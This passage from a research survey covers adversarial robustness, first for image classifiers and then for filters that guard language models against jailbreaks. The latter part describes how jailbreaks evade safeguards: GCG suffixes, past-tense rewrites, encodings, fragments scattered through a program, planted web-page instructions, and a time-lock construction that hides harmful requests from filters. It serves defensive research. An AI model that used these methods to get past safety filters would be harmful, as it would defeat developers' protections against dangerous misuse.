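An attacker who can exceed the search radius can look for a point deep inside the wrong class. Adversarial training gives little protection there, because it only sets the labels within the training radius. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) suggests that it even makes matters worse, because the network learns to assign high probabilities throughout the training radius and tends to keep doing so beyond it, where the label may be wrong.

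Some networks were trained on handwritten digits against changes of up to 0.3 and could refuse inputs when their reported probability was low. Attacks within 0.3 produced an error rate of 1.7%, and attacks within 0.4 produced 100%. The networks reported high probabilities for these errors, but the margins were not necessarily wide. The per-input check of Chen and colleagues stopped most attacks on digits at this radius, so most of the errors it faced probably had narrow margins or margins that were hard to widen.

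An attacker can also make a large change hard to notice. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images with smooth changes, such as gentle shifts in brightness, that were large in L2 or L∞ distance but inconspicuous to people. They aimed to get a wrong label with a strong certificate. One altered photo of a black swan was labelled "hook". The table shows the average radius that randomized smoothing certified for unaltered images and for altered, mislabelled ones.

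| Noise σ | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, altered | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

A defender who put more trust in images with larger certificates would have trusted the altered CIFAR-10 images over the genuine ones. The attack did worse on ImageNet at the higher noise levels, perhaps partly because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target labels there to save computation.

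The same problem occurred with a bounding method at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Averaged over eight larger CIFAR-10 networks, 28.8% of unaltered images got a certified correct label, while 32.7% of altered images got a certified wrong label.

All these certificates were true, apart from the small chance of error that smoothing allows. The attacker had moved the image farther than the certified radius, so no different label lay within that radius. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) concludes that certificates can't separate clean inputs from adversarial ones, since both can receive them. False certificates are a different problem, which a programmer can fix. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a bug in an earlier certifier that caused it to certify specially made inputs at any radius.

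### Changes that alter the true label

Adversarial examples change the model's label while the true label stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study the opposite failure, which they call an invariance error, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For example, a small change turns a 3 into a 5 for any human reader, but the model still labels it "3".

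Counter-Attack's guarantee gives no protection on these inputs, even against changes smaller than the search radius, because the label it preserves is wrong. If the model wrongly labels a digit "3" with a margin of 0.4 and the attacker changes the digit by 0.3, every point within 0.1 of the altered digit is still labeled "3", so a check with a search radius below 0.1 is certain to accept it.

Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to label altered digits. One of the researchers had edited 50 of the digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. For 88% of these, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. An automated method achieved this for 37% of digits. The researchers then compared models with people.

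| Model | Agreement with people, changes up to 0.3 | Agreement with people, changes up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust model of another design | 0% | 8% |

(The table covers only automatically altered digits whose label had changed for people. A model trained at 0.3 makes no promise about changes of 0.4.)

Another model had a proven accuracy of at least 87% on test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the hand-edited digits, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change of that size alters the correct label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) explains that evaluations usually assume this because nobody knows the true labels of all the nearby inputs.

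Tramèr and colleagues attribute such a model's good performance on ordinary test digits to how tidy the dataset is. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good sign of an 8 among centred, straightened digits, and changes of 0.4 barely affect it. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought models closer to human judgement, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network. A better measure of distance isn't an easy fix either, because the paper proves that constructing one that always puts images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

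The effect is weaker at the radii used for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that one label in ten stops fitting at 8/255, which suggests that the effect occurs even on the standard benchmark.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) alters images until people can't recognise them but the model still gives the original label. The model should refuse such images. On CIFAR-10, a network gave the original label a probability of nearly 100% after changes with an L2 norm of about 16. Five volunteers identified 85% of the unaltered images but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones, and for 83% of those they chose "cannot tell". Five people are too few for precise figures, but the gap is large. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy was just as vulnerable.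 Borji measured probabilities, not margins, so it is unclear how many of these images a per-input check would accept.

### Inputs far from the training data

A digit classifier must label even a photo of a shoe as some digit. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network assigns almost full confidence to its predictions on some inputs that look nothing like its training data.

The proof multiplies an input by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, so the line must enter a last region and stay there. Within that region, each label's score is a weighted sum of the input values, so every score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The lead of the label with the fastest-growing score therefore increases without limit, and its probability approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction,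 provided that no two labels have identical weights in that region.

Suppose there are two labels and the lead along the line is 2α − 2. The reported probability is 88% at α = 2 and 99.995% at α = 6. The boundary stays at α = 1, so the input also moves away from it as α grows. For almost every direction, the last region widens in proportion to α, so the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction grows too. The theorem is about probability, but the same reasoning implies that a check with any fixed search radius will accept the input once α is large enough.

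The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, but Hein and colleagues saw a similar effect. They scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network's confidence in some label reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the results back into the valid range for images, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of them. Its confidence was somewhat lower, 80.0% on average, for photos of house numbers, which fit none of its labels.

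### More computation, larger radii and more robust models

Extra computation helps a heuristic search find different labels it would otherwise miss. When the model is confidently wrong about an input, there is no different label to find, so even an exact search returns the same wrong answer.

A larger search radius catches the errors whose margins lie between the old radius and the new one, but it also causes more false alarms. No model can avoid these false alarms entirely. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that, for any radius, every classifier that uses more than one label on real-valued inputs has points where it is not locally robust.

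Making the model more robust reduces false alarms, but it can enlarge the regions where the model is wrong as well as those where it is right. When Yan and Weng trained their network adversarially against very small changes, the median margin rose from 0.23/255 to 0.85/255 for correctly classified images and from 0.04/255 to 0.13/255 for misclassified ones. The margin separated the two groups no better than before. Tramèr and colleagues found clearer harm with invariance errors, where training against larger changes steadily lowered the model's agreement with people.

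Yan and Weng train on the worst nearby version of each image that the network labels correctly, which pushes the boundary away. When the network gets an image wrong, they train on the most favourable nearby version instead, which lets mistakes stay close to the boundary. This tries to move errors from the accepted column to the flagged column. They report that the share of mistakes accepted, when the threshold lets 95% of correct answers through, falls by up to 21.62% compared with earlier methods. The method can learn only from mistakes on the training images, and it was not designed for an attacker who chooses the input.

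### Refusing on low probability

Other refusal rules can run alongside the check. The simplest refuses answers with a low reported probability, but it needs a model that reports low probabilities in the right places. Stutz and colleagues train for this with CCAT, the method that refused so many barely altered digits in the tests by Chen and colleagues. During training, they attack each image and change the target as the alteration grows. For an alteration of size r and a training radius ε, the correct label gets a weight of

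(1 − r/ε)¹⁰,

and the rest is spread evenly over all the labels. At a tenth of the radius the weight has already fallen to 35%, which helps explain those refusals. At the full radius the network should report the same probability for every label, and the hope is that it will continue to do so farther out.

The table compares CCAT with adversarial training. Both systems reject inputs that they classify with low probability, using thresholds that reject at most 1% of correctly labelled clean images. The figures in every row but the last are error rates on the inputs that are not rejected.

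| Attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, L∞ 0.3 (used in training) | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| Digits, L∞ 0.4 | 100.0% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2.0 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10, altered noise (share accepted) | 75.0% | 0.0% |

CCAT did far better on noise and on most kinds of attack not used in training, but barely better on larger L∞ changes to photographs. Testing it with only one attack can also understate its error rate. On photos of house numbers, the strongest single attack gave an error rate of 23.6%, while seven attacks combined, with many restarts, gave 39.1%.

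Hein and colleagues instead trained on noise and on the nearby points where the network was most certain. This lowered the network's average confidence on images of house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3% without hurting accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training data, average confidence stayed at 76.4%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and proves that this class eventually dominates far from the data. This prevents the far-away overconfidence described by the theorem about ReLU networks, but it guarantees little about images that resemble the training data.

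### Unfamiliar inputs, second opinions and human review

A detector can also compare a network's internal activity with the activity that clean images produce. Borji tested one on the unrecognisable CIFAR-10 images at a 5% false-alarm rate. It flagged all of them, while two detectors based on the network's output scores flagged none. When the attack took the detector into account, the detector flagged none of the images, and at least 99% of them kept their label. Such a detector is also little use against ordinary mistakes, such as a cat mistaken for a dog, because the images are of a familiar kind.

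Disagreement between models is another warning sign. Borji gave the altered images to a second network not used in the attack. It still gave the original label to 48.5% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images and about 10% of the ImageNet ones, but to about 97% of digits. A system that refused whenever the two networks disagreed would have caught about half of the CIFAR-10 images, nine tenths of the ImageNet images and almost none of the digits. An attacker who knows about the second network can try to fool both.

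Rejecting inputs on which two networks disagree also rejects some clean images that the first network classifies correctly. Borji's two CIFAR-10 networks were right on 93.5% and 90.2% of clean images, so they must disagree on between 3% and 16% of them. Inputs that both networks misclassify in the same way would still pass.

Human review can catch any error a person would recognise, but someone has to choose which inputs to review, and the check does not flag those on which the model is confidently wrong. One way to choose is to start with the inputs that have the smallest leads. In the study of disaster posts, the fifth of posts with the smallest leads contained about 58% of the errors, and the lowest two fifths contained 85%. But reviewers working in this order would reach the confident mistakes last. An operator can also send reviewers a random sample of accepted inputs to find some of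 these mistakes and estimate how common they are.

Refusing only a few inputs can't raise accuracy much, however well the operator chooses them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) had an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model refuse the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels. Clean accuracy on the rest rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. No choice of 2% could have raised robust accuracy above 60.7%.

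## The same check applied to prompts for language models

Chatbot developers often protect the language model with a filter that classifies each prompt as harmful or harmless and blocks the harmful ones. Attackers try to get past such safeguards with jailbreaks. One well-known method, GCG, appends a string of odd-looking words chosen by an algorithm. The string doesn't have to be subtle, because the attacker sends the prompt. A change therefore counts as "slight" if it adds no more than a set number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

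*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence called erase-and-check, which works like a per-input check for text. It deletes tokens from the incoming prompt in every way that could undo an allowed attack, then runs a filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter classifies any of them as harmful, the system flags the prompt.

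### One harmful version is enough

Suppose an attacker adds three meaningless words to "Write a phishing email", and the filter no longer recognises the request. The defender deletes words from the end, one at a time:

| Words deleted | Text the filter reads | Filter's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Write a phishing email marble thus seven | Harmless |
| 1 | Write a phishing email marble thus | Harmless |
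| 2 | Write a phishing email marble | Harmless |
| 3 | Write a phishing email | Harmful, so the system flags the prompt |

If the attacker adds at most d tokens and the defender tries every allowed deletion of up to d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. Erase-and-check therefore detects altered requests at least as often as the filter detects unaltered ones, whichever tokens the attacker adds.

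This makes the guaranteed detection rate easy to measure, because the test requires only ordinary harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues first used Llama 2, a general language model, as the filter, and it detected 92% of 520 harmful requests. They then trained a much smaller classifier, DistilBERT, which detected all 120 harmful requests in its test set.

The proof resembles the one for Counter-Attack, but the defender deletes text because the attacker adds it, as in Marro's reversed search for spam filters. The defender also looks only for a version of the prompt that is labeled harmful, because the only dangerous error is to label a harmful request harmless. With images, any change of label is a reason to refuse.

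Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with a majority vote over the same shortened versions, in the style of randomized smoothing. With up to 20 deletions, erase-and-check guarantees detection for up to 20 added tokens. The vote can guarantee it for at most 10, because it flags a prompt only when most of the versions look harmful.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless prompts the system flags. Kumar and colleagues see little point in an attack that makes a harmless prompt look harmful, since users would only be sabotaging themselves. Their reasoning is less convincing when a prompt includes text from a web page or an email, because someone else could plant a phrase there that triggers a refusal.

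### How many versions there are

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For an incoming prompt of 100 tokens, the defender has to run the filter this many times:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens added | Filter calls |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 166,751 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20 | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

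The third figure counts the full prompt plus every version with one, two or three of its 100 tokens deleted (1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700). Even on prompts averaging about 14 tokens, checking every deletion of up to six scattered tokens took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt on a high-end graphics chip. A 14-token prompt has 6,476 such versions, compared with about 1.3 billion for a 100-token prompt.

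Checking more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a filter mislabelled 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, it would flag about 2% of harmless prompts with 21 calls and 84% with 1,811. Real errors are far from independent because the versions are so similar. With up to 20 deletions from the end, the Llama 2 filter passed 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT passed 98%. DistilBERT, which was also trained on shortened harmless prompts, still passed 98.3% when the check could delete any single block of up to 30 tokens.

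These harmless prompts were easy, though. ChatGPT wrote them, and a typical one asks how solar energy works. In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) tested erase-and-check on 100 harmless queries from users of a public chatbot site, using the protected chat model as the filter, and it rejected almost all of them.

### Faster searches without the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also tried three faster searches, each with DistilBERT as the filter. The table shows how many harmful requests each search detected after GCG added 20 tokens to the end of each request. Without any deletions, the filter detected none.

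| Search | How it chooses deletions | Requests detected | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Tries 30% of the shortened versions | Over 90% | Under 0.03 seconds |
| Greedy | Nine times, deletes the token whose removal most raises the "harmful" score | Over 94% | Under 0.06 seconds |
| Gradient-guided | Gives each token a weight and adjusts the weights over 100 steps | 76% | Under 0.4 seconds |

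All three lose the guarantee because they may never try the deletion that restores the request. The random search has only a 30% chance of trying it, so its detection rate shows that the filter often recognises a request even when some of the added tokens remain. The random search can't raise more false alarms than the full search because it checks only a sample of the same versions. The greedy search flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts.

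In these tests, GCG optimized the added tokens to fool the filter on the full prompt and did not account for the deletions. An adaptive attacker could look for tokens that also fool the filter after partial deletions, which would leave the random search with little more than its 30% chance of finding the original prompt.

### Requests that deletion cannot restore

The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of the harmful requests even in their original form, so restoring those requests doesn't help. Similarly, an exact search doesn't help when an image model is wrong by a wide margin.

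Paraphrasing, translation and encodings such as Base64 are a larger gap, because they leave no original text to uncover. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them. Other attackers had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings.

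Some false alarms would remain even with a perfect filter. For example, the request "Explain how to build a bomb disposal robot" is harmless, but deleting its last two words leaves "Explain how to build a bomb", which a good filter should classify as harmful. The system therefore flags the full request, much as the image check rejects a non-adversarial image that lies close to a decision boundary.

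### Probing the model's own refusals

Gradient Cuff detects jailbreaks from the chatbot's own refusals, without a separate filter. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Hu and colleagues first sample ten responses and reject the prompt if more than half are refusals. Otherwise, they make ten copies of the prompt, slightly shifting the numbers that represent its words in a random direction for each copy, and sample ten responses to each. They reject the prompt if the refusal rate changes too steeply. This second check relies on their observation that refusal rates change more sharply around jailbreaks than around harmless prompts.

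The method needs up to 10 × (10 + 1) = 110 responses per prompt. On Llama 2, a small chat model, it rejected 88.3% of jailbreaks and 2.2% of harmless queries. On Vicuna, another small chat model, it rejected 74.3% of jailbreaks and 3.4% of harmless queries. The first step alone caught 69.8% of the jailbreaks on Llama 2 and 29.6% on Vicuna.

Hu and colleagues also adapted three attacks to the detector. Most of the results barely changed, but on Vicuna the rejection rate for one attack fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. Stronger adaptive attacks may evade the detector more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time.

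### Letting the model reason for longer

A developer can also spend the extra computation on letting the model reason longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason in writing. The researchers varied how long the models reasoned, without training them against the attacks or telling them what to expect. Unlike erase-and-check, this method doesn't search neighbouring prompts and comes with no guarantee.

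In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer with 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, and another used a second language model that learned from up to 25 failed attempts. More examples or attempts helped the attacker, but for a fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained planted instructions.

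Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They wrote 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tested each level with prompts written for the others.

| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

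The highest level took about twice as many attempts to break as the lowest, but people still broke it. The middle levels took similar numbers of attempts, and with only 20 successes per level, small differences could easily be due to chance.

More reasoning did not help when it was unclear what the model should refuse. When asked how people used to plagiarise academic work without being caught, the model described common methods. The automatic grader counted this as a failure, although nothing in the answer was illegal. Rewriting harmful requests in the past tense raised one attack's highest success rate from under 5% to 25%, and longer reasoning did not lower that rate.

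Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. A "think less" prompt made o1-mini reason more briefly and fail more often, though it worked less well on o1-preview. At every level but the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers who could set the numbers representing their words to any value soon succeeded almost every time, but ordinary users don't have that access.

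Later studies found limits to when extra reasoning helps. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also become more robust with extra reasoning, but that longer reasoning makes models less robust if attackers can see the intermediate steps. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computation helps most when models are already fairly robust, so it works better as a complement to adversarial training than as a replacement.

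### Filters weaker than the model

A filter normally has to use much less compute than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that an attacker can exploit this difference. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

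The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many processors. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. Starting from 2 with n = 77 and t = 10, the results are

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16.

The puzzle's creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Anyone can factor 77, but when n is a product of two huge primes, no one knows a shortcut that works without the factors.

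The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. To hide the puzzle and the encrypted request, the attacker takes a program that writes harmless prompts by choosing words partly at random, and replaces the random choices with their bits. The resulting prompt looks like any other. The model in the proof recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

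This doesn't contradict the guarantee of erase-and-check, since no deletion turns the prompt back into a readable request. Running thousands of filter calls in parallel wouldn't help either, because the squarings have to happen one after another.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but point out that attackers have exploited security flaws that at first looked artificial. The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that filters fail for the models people use.

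They also prove that a filter that reads the model's answers can fail even if it has more computing time than the model. In that proof, however, whether an answer is harmful depends on the solution to a hidden puzzle. They note that such a filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer.

### Filters in use

The theorem on prompt filters assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Developers have this access to their own models, and some now use it to build filters that need less computation. A probe is a very small classifier that runs on the activations a model already computes while processing text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

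Their paper describes filters at the AI company Anthropic that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of users' requests. The new one runs a probe on every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The probe and the classifier both read the model's response along with the prompt, which makes disguised requests easier to recognise.

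Hired attackers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions so that the designs could be compared. The table counts an attack as serious if it produced more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious attacks found | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
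| One filter for the whole conversation | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last three systems have faced too few serious attacks to be ranked by robustness. The differences in compute are much clearer. The system in the first row added 23% to the compute required, while the probe-based one adds less than 1%. Erase-and-check would multiply the compute of any filter by at least 21 if it allowed for 20 added tokens.

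The system refuses 0.05% of requests, so false alarms can't exceed that share. If one request in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught every attack, about one refusal in five would be correct. At the same attack rate, only about one flag in 2,000 would be correct for the image check that flags 20% of honest inputs. But these filters come with no proof, and their record depends on how hard people have tried to break them.

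Google has had a similar experience with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) estimates that monitoring every conversation with a second, equally capable model could double the cost. Probes are far cheaper, but those trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones.

A developer may also choose to accept many false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that misuse could be catastrophic. It sent the blocked requests to a less capable fallback model.

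By September 2026, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates, according to an Anthropic help page. To disrupt coordinated attacks, the company charges for requests in those categories that it blocks before the model has written anything. Failed attempts then cost the attacker money, which brings the defence a little closer to being computationally robust in Marro's sense.
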